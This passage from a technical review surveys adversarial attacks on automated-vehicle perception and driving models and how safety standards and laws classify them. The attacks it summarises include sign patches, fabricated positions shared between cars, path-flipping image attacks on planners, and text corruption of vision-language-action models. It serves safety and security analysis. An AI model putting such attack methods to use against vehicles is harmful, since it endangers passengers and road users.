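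Both successful combinations hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. No attack worked on that car's speed-limit recognition. An attack with a published transfer rate of 89.8% failed against all four cars. Because each combination was run only three times, one that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 63%.

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car in front of an ordinary sign for one to three seconds, covered the sign, waited for up to a minute, and drove past. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign correctly. Standard tracking usually keeps an object for less than three seconds, so these cars must store a detected sign until they have passed its position.

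Storage changes what an attacker has to achieve. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₘ be the chances that the attack works at each of m *detection moments*, which are periods just long enough for the car to store a sign. To hide a sign, the attack must work at every moment, because a single detection is enough to store it. To invent a sign, it needs to work only once:

chance of hiding a sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

chance of inventing a sign = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

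With p = 0.9 and ten moments, the chance of hiding the sign is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance of inventing one is 1 − 0.1¹⁰, or practically 100%. Both results assume that the moments are independent, but the same pattern, light and camera affect all of them. If the attack always worked at all ten moments or at none, both chances would be 90%. Real values probably lie between these extremes, so storage should make hiding harder than inventing, but perhaps by less than if the moments were independent.

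The number of moments also depends on speed. A car that first detects a sign from 50 m away takes about 22 seconds to reach it at 5 mph, but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If the car needs one second to store a sign and p is 0.9, the formula gives a hiding attack about a 9% chance of success at 5 mph and 71% at 35 mph. The slow car-park test may therefore make these systems look more resistant than they would be on the road.

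Wang and colleagues applied slightly more general versions of the formulas to published attacks, averaging over common road speeds and storage times of up to a second. Three hiding attacks designed with full knowledge of the detector had average success rates of 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5% per image. The corresponding system-level rates, calculated with the formula, were 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. Another published method can both hide and invent signs. When it was transferred to unknown detectors, its estimated system-level success rate was 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for inventing.

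Storing signs cannot fully explain why the attacks failed. One of the four cars did not store signs, yet every attack on it failed. The only car that any attack fooled did store them.

Storing detections protects a car against a pattern that hides a sign only some of the time, but it also turns a momentary false detection into a lasting one, which could cause an unnecessary stop or a wrong speed limit. An attack that makes a car misread one speed limit as another must work close to the sign if later readings replace the stored one, or at the first detection if they do not.

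### When detection precision and driving safety diverge

Errors can also leave the car's planned path unchanged. Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles*, compared the accuracy of entire object lists with the safety of the paths a planner derived from them. They attacked DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, two networks that locate objects in three dimensions using a pair of cameras, on 600 recorded driving scenes. For each scene, a planner looked for a path to a goal 15 m away in the same lane or a neighbouring one.

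The planner produced a single path per scene and never received new images, so this was not a closed-loop test. The *safe driving rate* is the share of scenes in which the planner found a path and that path was collision-free. Even with perfectly accurate object lists, the rate was 98.0% for staying in lane and 85.2% for moving to the right-hand lane.

A faint change to every pixel greatly reduced DSGN's precision but hardly affected the paths. Average precision on easily visible objects fell from 70.94% to 21.99% after one step of the attack, and to almost zero after three. After three steps, the safe driving rate for staying in lane was unchanged at 95.8%. For moving right, it fell from 83.0% to 81.5%, and the collision rate rose from 1.7% to 3.6%.

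Zhang and colleagues found that such attacks tend to create false objects at the roadside, which lower precision but do not block the car. The precision score also requires the detected box to overlap the true one by more than 70%, so a vehicle detected slightly out of place counts as an error even though the planner would still avoid it.

Adversarial patches had the opposite effect on Stereo R-CNN. When the patch appeared in the part of the image the car was heading towards, average precision on easy objects fell only from 56.47% to 47.82%, but the safe driving rate for staying in lane fell from 95.3% to 54.7%. The patch's location accounted for much of the difference. In tests with randomly placed patches, the safe driving rate was 74.4% when the patch was on the car's intended side and 90.1% when it was elsewhere, compared with 88.1% without a patch.

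Most of that loss of safe driving came from scenes where the planner found no path because false objects blocked the way. It found a path in 57.5% of scenes, down from 96.4%, while collisions rose from 1.1% to 4.7% of the paths it did find. A car with no path would probably stop or hand over to its driver. This can be dangerous on a motorway but only inconvenient in a side street, so an analyst should assess these failures separately from collisions.

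The effect also depended on the detector. The same type of patch, optimised for DSGN, left that detector's safe driving rate for staying in lane unchanged at 95.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a stage in DSGN that pools image features over regions of several sizes, which weakens the influence of a small patch.

### Small errors that tracking and prediction amplify

A tracker can filter out brief errors, but it lets through small errors that persist in the same direction. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) exploited this in *collaborative perception*, where nearby vehicles share sensor information to cover each other's blind spots. Their attacker controls one of the participating vehicles. That vehicle's messages carry a valid identity, so authenticating the sender does not stop the attack.

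The attacker shifts a real vehicle's position in the shared data by up to 0.5 m, because inventing or removing a vehicle would obviously conflict with the victim's own sensors. In replayed driving data, repeated shifts of this size added up to a tracking error of about 1.4 m. The prediction module treated the drift as real motion and projected it forward, so the forecast path was off by about 3 to 5 m on average.

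The researchers then tested the attack in a closed loop in the driving simulator CARLA, with a victim car that ran its own tracking, prediction and speed control. They tried two variants:

- In 12 cases, the attacker made a vehicle in the next lane appear to move into the victim's lane. The victim braked without need in 9 cases, on clear roads where it would otherwise have kept its speed. On average it lost 11.7 km/h, or 52% of its speed, within a second.
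- In 10 cases, the attacker made a stationary vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be out of the way. The victim braked late in 4 cases. The time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5 seconds, and in the worst case to 0.1 seconds.

These counts are too small for precise rates, and the victim was travelling at only around 22 km/h in the worst cases. They do show the complete chain from a small position error to a wrong use of the brakes. Unnecessary braking may harm nobody on an empty road but could cause a rear-end collision in dense traffic.

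The paper also states that the attack triggers dangerous behaviour in up to 50% of scenarios. That figure comes from the replayed data, in which the forecast placed another vehicle within 3 m of the victim but the victim could not react. The closed-loop counts are better evidence of what a car would do.

### Designs without an object list

Some end-to-end systems have no separate tracker to filter or amplify an error. In one of the 21 attacks reviewed by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, a patterned billboard changed the network's steering angle in such a system.

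Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, studied the simplest form of this design on small research vehicles. A network maps each camera image to a target point on the road, and a controller converts the point directly into a steering command. False lane lines from a projector caused large steering deviations without slowing the computer. Delaying or flooding the data lowered the frame rate but had little direct effect on steering. The vehicles moved at 1 to 2 m/s and used a single camera, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about road traffic.

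More advanced planners choose among ready-made paths. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on four such planners, DiffusionDrive and three versions of GTRS. Each planner converts camera images into a numerical map of the surroundings seen from above. It then scores a fixed set of candidate paths, up to 16,384 in the largest version, and outputs the highest-scoring one. None of the four checks the chosen path afterwards against simple rules of geometry or motion.

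If a safe path scores only slightly higher than a dangerous one, a small change in the image can reverse their order and switch the car's plan to an entirely different path. The attack searches for such switches by rewarding paths that drive forward regardless of traffic, drift sideways or brake abruptly.

The collision rate depended heavily on what the attack targeted. With the same limit on pixel changes, an attack that distorted the network's internal image features left DiffusionDrive's collision rate at about 1%, while the attack on the chosen path raised it to 38.42%. In another experiment, the researchers digitally added a single adversarial patch to images of nearby vehicles. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the automated car was at fault for a collision.

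| Planner | Unattacked, pixel experiment | Pixel attack | Unattacked, patch experiment | Random patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.99% | 38.42% | 1.30% | 2.15% | 13.56% |
| GTRS-DP | 11.28% | 50.65% | 9.34% | 9.24% | 10.68% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.51% | 45.04% | 2.59% | 2.60% | 9.12% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.90% | 25.82% | 0.69% | 0.73% | 2.90% |

The pixel attack assumes the attacker knows the planner completely and can alter each front-camera image differently inside the car. The patch requires less access but must work in every scene, which helps explain its weaker effect. The patch raised GTRS-DP's collision rate by little more than one percentage point.

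Vulnerability also varied with how a planner scores its candidate paths. GTRS-Dense, which had the lowest collision rate under the pixel attack, combines several scores, including predictions of whether a path will lead to a collision or leave the road. But all the scores depend on the same camera features, so one altered image can corrupt them together, much as a common cause failure can disable redundant sensors.

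These results come from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded scenes. The planner does not receive new images as it follows a path, so the results are not closed loop. A real car replans many times a second and might correct a bad path or follow several in a row.

The study also reports *attack success rates*, which are much less informative than collision rates. A random patch counted as successful in 42% to 55% of cases, though it hardly changed the collision rates. Against GTRS-DP, the optimised patch had a success rate of 61%, only slightly higher than the random patch's 55%.

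### Driving models that also process text

*Vision-language-action models* take camera images and text as input. Some of them write a short explanation of the situation before they output a path. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) tested two such models from NVIDIA, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5, in *ReasonBreak*. They left the images unchanged and corrupted the text with random capitals, scrambled words and wrong characters, similar to the errors a faulty speech or text interface might introduce.

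The closed-loop test used 50 driving clips in a simulator. At each step, the model received a new random corruption, with no search for an especially harmful one. An attack on the path counted as successful if the car's position error exceeded that of an unattacked run by more than 0.5 m for at least four consecutive steps. These attacks succeeded in 72% of clips with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5.

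An attack could count as successful without causing a crash. A deviation of half a metre may be harmless on a wide road but serious beside a cyclist. With a threshold of 3 m, the success rates fell to 32% and 20%. Some of the deviation may also be due to chance, since the simulator's behaviour varies between runs even without an attack. Subtracting the error of one unattacked run does not remove that variation.

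The effect on actual incidents was smaller and less consistent. Successful attacks on Alpamayo 1 added about three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 already left the road often without an attack, and some corrupted inputs reduced the number of these incidents by pushing the car off a path that would have led off the road anyway. The total can therefore fall even when the attack causes new failures in other clips. To find those failures, an analyst has to compare each attacked run with the unattacked run of the same clip. When cars drove in the wrong lane or left the road both with and without the attack, they did so on average 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier under attack.

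The written explanations were a poor guide to what the car would do. A corrupted input could change either the explanation or the path while leaving the other nearly the same. In the six clips where Alpamayo 1 left the road, its explanations had changed noticeably beforehand, but its position had hardly deviated from the unattacked run. In the four clips with collisions, both had changed beforehand. This is only weak evidence because there were so few clips, but it gives little support to monitoring such a car by reading its explanations.

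The paper's highest success rate, 89%, is for changes to the explanation in an open-loop test. The researchers could try up to 100 corrupted versions of the text, and the attack counted as successful if one of them worked. Clearly worded malicious instructions had little effect in the same setting, so the models were more sensitive to garbled spelling than to harmful content.

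## How standards and laws classify adversarial inputs

How a carmaker classifies the printed pattern near the stop sign determines which of its engineers deal with it. Functional safety engineers handle faults, SOTIF engineers handle functional insufficiencies, and cybersecurity engineers handle attacks. Each group works to different standards, which require different methods and evidence.

| Classification | Standard | Main method | What the carmaker must show |
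|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | ISO 26262 | HARA, then development and testing to the resulting ASIL | It took the measures the ASIL demands, and the system meets its safety goals |
| Functional insufficiency | ISO 21448 | Search for triggering conditions, then tests in known and unknown scenarios | The remaining risk of hazardous behaviour is acceptable |
| Security attack | ISO/SAE 21434 | TARA | It identified the attack paths and dealt with their risks |

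"Attack" describes how the pattern got there, while "fault" and "functional insufficiency" describe the weakness in the car that the pattern exploits. A carmaker can therefore apply more than one of these terms to the same event, with the risk that each team assumes another is responsible.

### ISO 26262: a fault that nobody can locate

ISO 26262 gives little support to the first classification, because a network that misses the sign may have intact hardware and correct code. Engineers who treat the weakness as a systematic fault would have to find the mistake and correct it. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) explain in *The Interaction between "Artificial Intelligence" and "the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems"* that conventional methods struggle with this because they divide a program into small units that an engineer can analyse and test separately, such as a C function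 of a few lines, and learned behaviour does not divide up in this way.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compared nine standards and laws with five known weaknesses of DNNs, including lack of robustness. They found that ISO 26262 covered none of the five. The standard still governs the processor, the conventional software and the brakes. Its Part 2 also requires companies to maintain communication between functional safety and cybersecurity staff, but that requirement does not settle who must deal with adversarial inputs.

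### ISO 21448: the right model, but attackers are out of scope

The cause-and-effect model of ISO 21448 fits the stop-sign example closely, because the pattern exposes a weakness in a system that is working as built. As Abrecht and colleagues point out, clause 11 also requires the maker to validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires monitoring in the field to check the estimate of that risk and find new risks.

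ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the vehicle's surroundings but leaves attacks on security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. A poster that hides a stop sign from the vehicle's neural network falls under ISO 21448 if an advertiser put it up without intending that effect, but under ISO/SAE 21434 if an attacker did so on purpose, even though the network receives the same image and makes the same error.

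The exclusion has a practical reason. Engineers can estimate how often cars encounter snow or low sun, and next winter will probably resemble the last one, but the frequency of an attack can change within days of someone publishing a pattern that works.

### The Bosch safety concerns

Bosch engineers developed a framework based on the underlying weakness, regardless of whether someone triggers it intentionally. Willers and colleagues listed nine safety concerns in 2020. Abrecht and colleagues expanded the list to fourteen in 2024 and sorted the concerns into four groups: the open world where the car drives, the data, the characteristics of DNNs, and the way engineers analyse and evaluate the network. Brittleness is in the group for DNN characteristics.

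The framework concentrates on sources because the same wrong output can come from several of them. A network may miss a stop sign because its training data contained no sign of that design, because someone labelled the training images wrongly, or because an adversarial patch is in view. Better labels would help with the labelling errors but do little about the patch. One measure can also help with several concerns. For example, combining different sensors can compensate for both adversarial patches and detections that come and go between video frames.

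Brittleness covers both natural and hostile triggers. Changes in lighting, weather and sensor noise can cause large changes in a network's output, and so can an adversarial input or even an ordinary object. Abrecht and colleagues cite a network that detected a monkey as a person after researchers pasted a guitar over it. In this view, low sun and a printed adversarial pattern are two triggering conditions for the same weakness, so the engineers responsible for the network's safety are responsible for that weakness even when an attacker triggers it.

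Natural and adversarial failures need separate tests even when they share a source. Engineers can sample natural conditions by driving in them, but they have to search for adversarial inputs, since a network that tolerates random noise may still fail under a small change chosen to mislead it. *Adversarial training*, in which developers train the network on attacked images with the correct labels, is a defense against attacks, but it can lower the network's performance on ordinary images or make it less robust to some natural disturbances.

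Willers and colleagues also apply threat models, a tool from security, to safety work. They argue that engineers must state a threat model before choosing a defence. No threat model is suitable by default, they say, so engineers must justify their choice in each case until a standard defines one. For automated vehicles, they consider attacks that edit pixels inside the car probably negligible. A carmaker that tests only against faint changes to every pixel has therefore also chosen a threat model, and that model is probably unsuitable.

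Abrecht and colleagues limit the framework to perception networks trained mainly on labelled data, and note that end-to-end driving systems raise further questions.

### ISO/SAE 21434: a process without a test for networks

ISO/SAE 21434 treats the pattern as one threat among many. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) summarises the steps, which look like this for the stop-sign car:

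- The *asset* is the sign detector's output, and the property to protect is its integrity.
- The *damage scenario* is that the car enters the junction without stopping. The analyst rates its impact as severe, major, moderate or negligible, using criteria derived from ISO 26262.
- The *threat scenario* is that a pattern in the scene makes the detector miss the sign.
- The *attack path* is the series of steps the attacker takes, such as computing the pattern on a surrogate network, printing it and fixing it near the sign.

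The standard also recommends a *cybersecurity case*, an argument for the security of the system or component, supported by documents from its development.

ISO/SAE 21434 prescribes no particular technical methods and has no requirements specific to autonomous vehicles or road infrastructure. An analyst can use it to record a printed adversarial pattern on a road sign and decide how to respond, but it does not specify how often a sign detector may fail under attack or how to measure that failure rate. A road authority usually owns the sign, so the carmaker cannot protect it the way it protects a control unit.

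A companion document, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, may make the demands more specific. According to a presentation by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2025), the document introduces Cybersecurity Assurance Levels, which set how thoroughly engineers must carry out security activities, somewhat as an ASIL does for safety. The draft also defines *targeted attack feasibility*, the feasibility rating an attack should have once the protective measures are in place. For the stop sign, a carmaker could set a target for how hard it should be to produce a working pattern, and would then need robustness tests to show that the network meets it. In December 2025 the drafters expected targeted attack feasibility to appear only in an informative annex, so it would not be mandatory.

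### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for the network, but no hazard analysis

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is the road-vehicle document that deals most directly with weaknesses in trained networks. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how engineers divide the work between ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262. They first decide which parts of the vehicle ISO 26262 still covers unchanged. They then allocate safety requirements to the AI system and its models, which come under ISO/PAS 8800.

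According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the sources of the detailed requirements for the AI system include the safety requirements allocated to it, a definition of its input space, its safety properties, safety analyses, and insufficiencies that appear in operation. Several of these could cover adversarial patterns. Engineers might, for example, include signs with stickers in the input space or require a minimum detection rate under a stated attack. Pavlitska and colleagues add that the document addresses lack of robustness directly and recommends redundancy, robustness testing and data augmentation (enlarging the training set with altered copies of its images).

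However, the document depends on an earlier hazard and risk analysis, which is outside its scope and is left to engineers working on the whole vehicle under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or a more specific standard. If those engineers have excluded deliberate attacks, the team that trains the network may never receive a requirement about adversarial patterns. The introduction lists related safety and AI publications but no cybersecurity standard.

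*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises another assumption. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component, such as error rates. The paper argues that existing standards do not achieve this for Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves under limited conditions and ask the driver to take over when needed. Setting such targets is at least as hard for attacks, because a target of one missed sign in a million means little unless it also specifies how many of those signs carry an adversarial pattern.

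ISO lists the 2024 edition as due to be revised, and a register of new work items from ISO (2026) includes proposals dated 10 February 2026 for a Part 1 on definitions and concepts and a Part 2 on general requirements.

### Should security engineers handle deliberate attacks alone?

There are good reasons to leave attacks to security engineers. Unlike bad weather, attackers adapt when a detector improves. Wooderson and colleagues describe the contest as uneven because a manufacturer has limited time to find weaknesses before it approves a vehicle for production, while attackers have the vehicle's whole service life and need to succeed only once. Security teams are used to this and already follow published attacks and handle reports of new vulnerabilities. A second process in the safety department could duplicate their work or produce conflicting requirements.

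This division is weak because a printed pattern does not breach anything that security engineers normally protect. The attacker sends no message to the car, steals no key and changes no software. Other teams control the possible remedies, such as a different neural network, a second sensor or a more cautious planner. Safety engineers also better understand the braking distances, tracking and traffic that determine whether a remedy is good enough.

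Suppose the SOTIF team excludes the pattern because it is an attack. The security team records it, judges that the attacker needs some skill and physical access to the site, and asks the perception team to make the network more robust. The perception team has requirements for rain, glare and sensor noise, so it tests the network under those conditions. Each team has followed a standard, but none has tested the sign detector on an adversarial pattern.

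Pavlitska and colleagues conclude that neither safety analysis nor security analysis alone fully covers the failures caused by weaknesses in deep neural networks. They propose doing the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) jointly with the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). One reasonable division of work would be for security engineers to decide which attackers to expect and safety engineers to decide which effects on the car are tolerable. The network's developers would then have to test against both decisions.

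### ISO/IEC TR 5469: what clause 8.5 recommends

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 deals with this boundary more explicitly than the road-vehicle standards. It applies across industries and provides information but sets no requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces it unchanged as an Indian standard. Clause 8.5 divides inputs crafted to make an AI system misbehave into two groups.

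Some inputs corrupt how the software executes, as in a buffer overflow, where the attacker supplies more data than the program has reserved memory for and the excess overwrites other data or instructions. The report refers engineers to established IT security standards for these attacks. Other inputs make the model compute a wrong answer while the software runs correctly. The report states that best practice and existing standards for non-AI systems "are not sufficient" for these inputs.

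Conventional security checks do not detect a printed pattern on a stop sign that causes a car's neural network to misclassify the sign. They can confirm that the image came from the car's own camera, that nobody altered it on the way to the processor, that the file has a valid format, and that the network's parameters are the ones the developer approved. All these checks pass because the image is an accurate record of the street. The error arises in how the network interprets the image, which none of the checks examines.

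Under Clause 8.5, engineers first evaluate an attack's net effect on functional safety, then decide whether countermeasures are necessary and how strong they should be. The clause does not require protection against every possible adversarial input. According to the report, whether an attack is possible depends heavily on the equipment around the model, including the camera and the image processing that comes before the network.

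The closed-loop stop-sign tests support this order of work. Under firm braking, the published attacks caused no missed stops until researchers redesigned them to account for the rest of the car. The evaluation therefore has to include attacks designed against the whole car.

Under the clause, engineers also consider who could carry out the attack and who could suffer from it. If the only possible victims are also the only possible attackers, engineers may in some cases leave out protection. A machine in a locked room might qualify if its sole operator is the only person who can enter and could mislead its camera only at personal risk. Road traffic hardly ever qualifies, because an attacker can put up an adversarial pattern and walk away, leaving the car's passengers and a crossing cyclist in danger. Owners who trick their own car's camera also endanger other people.

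**Conflicts between attack resilience and safety.** Two notes to the clause state that the properties that protect a system against malicious inputs contradict those that ensure functional safety. The report leaves the conflict to "higher level" decisions about whether the system is suitable for its purpose. The notes give no example, but adversarial training can produce such a conflict because it may improve resistance to adversarial patterns but reduce accuracy on ordinary roads. Similarly, a monitor that stops the car whenever an image looks suspicious could prevent one accident but cause another on a motorway.

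Such conflicts are hard to avoid partly because, as the report explains elsewhere, training data added to reduce one risk can also change how well a network handles others. After adding attacked images to the training set, a developer would have to repeat the tests for rain, darkness and unusual signs. In conventional software, engineers usually design safety measures so that they do not interfere with each other, and can verify each one separately.

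Still, the notes are too sweeping if they mean that every protective measure reduces safety, and "can conflict" would be more accurate than "are contradictory". The same clause recommends *supervision functions*, which take over when they detect a safety problem. For example, one that limits speed near a mapped junction could help whether glare or a printed pattern has hidden the sign.

The clause also rates the threat higher than later evidence supports. It states that practical attacks seem very likely because adversarial inputs usually transfer well between models and many systems use publicly known networks. In the 2024 tests of four commercial cars, however, most published attacks failed. Later evidence better supports the clause's caution about defences. The clause states that attackers have defeated several methods for cleaning or randomly altering images, and recommends testing such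 methods against patterns computed with expectation over transformation.

### The successor: ISO/IEC TS 22440

An AI committee and a functional safety committee are working together on the successor project, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to the proposal on the website of the British standards body BSI, existing cross-industry functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems.

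Standards on AI and functional safety are moving from providing information to setting requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems Part 1* describes a document with requirements for using AI within a safety function, using conventional technology to keep an AI system safe, and using AI to develop safety functions. Engineers are to apply it alongside the functional safety standards for their industry. Part 3 contains worked examples and, according to the BSI website, discusses in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

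The series was still in draft in spring 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change considerably, so manufacturers could not yet treat it as settled practice.

### The EU AI Act and its limited reach

Standards bind a manufacturer only where a law, a contract or an authority requires them. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, explicitly mentions adversarial inputs. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

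Article 15 of the EU AI Act treats accidental and deliberate causes separately. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and lists technical redundancy as one solution. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The Act therefore classifies adversarial inputs as a cybersecurity matter, but makes the same provider responsible for meeting both paragraphs.

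Article 15 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on vehicle type approval and civil aviation. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk AI in products covered by Section B laws from most of the Act, including Article 15. Other articles instead require the Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes future rules under those product laws.

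Medical devices appear in Section A of the Act as adopted in 2024, so Article 15 covers a device directly if its AI counts as high-risk. AI generally counts as high-risk if it is the device itself or a safety component, and if an independent body must assess the product before sale. Article 15 was originally due to apply to such products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the supporting standards were late.

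One of those standards is prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, a CEN-CENELEC draft covering high-risk AI systems. BSI traces the proposal to a draft request from the Commission in May 2022. The draft went out for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and publication is planned for January 2027. If the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, products that comply with it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

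The draft follows the Act's list of measures and has a clause on adversarial testing. The provider must identify relevant attacks, design and carry out tests, and state what it assumes the attacker knows. The draft also covers acceptance criteria. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider may use another and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft acknowledges that no set of measures can eliminate every risk.

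The draft's definition of an adversarial example fits the stop-sign attack poorly because it requires a "small perturbation" compared with a typical input, whereas a patch can completely change the pixels it covers. A provider who tested only small perturbations could therefore miss the physical patterns that matter most in traffic. The draft's definition of model evasion is broader and covers any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs.

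### UN Regulation 155

UN Regulation 155 is the main binding cybersecurity rule for road vehicles. According to Wooderson and colleagues, it is part of type approval in markets such as the EU, Japan and South Korea. A manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system and a separate approval for each vehicle type. To get the vehicle approval, it must assess the risks to that type, protect the vehicle against them and test the protection. ISO/SAE 21434 offers a process for much of this work, although the regulation allows manufacturers to use another.

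The regulation does not mention adversarial inputs by name, but its annex of threats includes manipulating the information that a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet that disturbs a gearbox sensor. A pattern that misleads a camera is similar, since in both cases the attacker changes what the sensor measures without entering the car's network. Wooderson and colleagues likewise treat small stickers on road signs as a security risk. However, the regulation defines cybersecurity in terms of threats to electrical or electronic components, so one could argue that the definition does not cover a sticker that touches only the sign.

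On this reading, a carmaker should include adversarial patterns in its risk assessment, but the regulation sets no detection rate that the car must reach or robustness test that it must pass. WP.29, the UN forum that develops the regulation, was discussing rules for AI in vehicles in 2025, though Wooderson and colleagues described their content and timing as unclear.

### Aviation and medical devices

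The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) links security and safety more explicitly. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. EASA asks applicants to identify information security risks that affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning, reduce those risks, and verify that the measures work. An applicant whose system uses a neural network to detect runways would therefore need to analyze attacks on that network and use the results in the safety assessment.

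The concept paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA took a step towards formal rules on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation by publishing Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The proposal draws on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Separate EU rules, Part-IS, already require many aviation organisations to manage information security risks that could affect flight safety, whether or not AI is involved.

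In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles adversarial inputs mainly through its cybersecurity reviews of devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is not specific to AI, applies to devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that such a device is secure and have a plan to address vulnerabilities found after sale.

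The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software treats adversarial inputs as a cybersecurity threat. It lists model evasion, in which someone crafts or alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, alongside data poisoning and model theft. It recommends that manufacturers explain in the cybersecurity part of their application how they address such threats. For a network that looks for tumours in scans, this could mean showing how the device protects images sent from the scanner and how the network performs on altered ones. The guidance sets no numerical threshold for this evidence.

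## Finding hazards and attack paths in one analysis

Several methods let safety and security engineers look for hazards and attack paths together, so that neither team assumes the other will handle an attack such as a printed pattern near a stop sign. One method starts from the system's functions, another from the data that flows between its parts, and another from the commands its controllers give.

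### A joint HARA and TARA

In the joint HARA and TARA that Pavlitska and colleagues propose, both teams work from one shared description of the system. The researchers chose these two methods because automotive standards already require them. Their example is the camera-based perception module of a car at Level 3 or above, and the analysis has six steps:

1. Both teams define the *item*, the system under study. Camera images enter the perception module, and a list of objects or a labelled map of the image goes to the planner.
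2. The safety engineers state what the module has to do and how it could fail. The security engineers list the assets and set a security goal for each. Pavlitska and colleagues name six assets and keep the three that weaknesses of DNNs affect directly: the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the network, and the perception outputs.
3. The safety engineers identify hazards, and the security engineers write threat scenarios for each asset.
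4. Each team assesses its own list. The HARA uses its three usual criteria, while the TARA uses impact and feasibility.
5. The teams turn these assessments into an ASIL for each hazard and a risk level for each threat.
6. The HARA ends with safety goals and the TARA with a decision on how to treat each risk.

The researchers applied the workflow to five weaknesses of DNNs. For one of these, lack of robustness, the hazard in the HARA is that the network misclassifies a crafted input and the car crashes or misses an object. Controllability is rated C3, the worst grade, because a car at Level 4 or above has no driver to take over. The safety goal is that perception models shall be robust against adversarial manipulation of the sensor inputs or the surroundings.

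The TARA contains three threat scenarios for the same weakness:

| Asset | Threat scenario | Feasibility | Risk | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | A crafted object in the scene adds malicious noise to the data | Medium: needs physical access | High | Robust training, attack detection |
| DNN behaviour | Manipulated training images poison the network | High: easy to inject | High | Monitoring of the dataset's integrity |
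| Perception outputs | A sticker on a vehicle makes the network see an empty road | Medium: needs physical proximity | High | Physical robustness, adversarial training |

The joint analysis connects the sticker to a collision that nobody in the car can prevent. A HARA alone would probably record that the car can fail to detect a vehicle ahead, but it has no step for identifying who might cause this deliberately. The sticker and the possible crash would both appear in a TARA, which has no rating for whether someone on board could still prevent the crash.

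Combining the analyses also changes the assessment of some other weaknesses. Slow processing, a timing problem in the HARA, is also a security problem in the TARA because an attacker could provoke it with flickering lights. Physically implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, have a fairly low safety impact in the HARA because a driver may still regain control. The researchers consider them more serious for security because an attacker could insert objects that mislead the car without triggering its usual safety responses.

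The safety goal in the example calls for a robust network, but in ISO 26262 a safety goal applies to the whole vehicle. Such a goal might require the car not to hit a vehicle ahead, which engineers could achieve with a radar or a more cautious planner. By contrast, no known training method makes a network robust against every manipulation.

The researchers acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgement, and other experts might disagree. For example, they rate poisoning as more feasible than a sticker attack, although the attacker must get images into the developer's training data. In step 2, they also set aside the training pipeline as not directly affected by the weaknesses, yet poisoning works through that pipeline. They did not compare the joint analysis with a separate HARA and TARA by other teams, so its advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

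### Guide words for data flows

A HARA and a TARA treat the perception module largely as a single unit. A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), developed for chemical plants in the early 1970s, examines the connections between the parts. In an example from *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), a team with mixed expertise combines the item "valve" with the parameter "flow" and the guide words "too much", then discusses whether too much flow could be dangerous. The standard guide words do not cover the tasks of an automated vehicle, so engineers have to adapt them.

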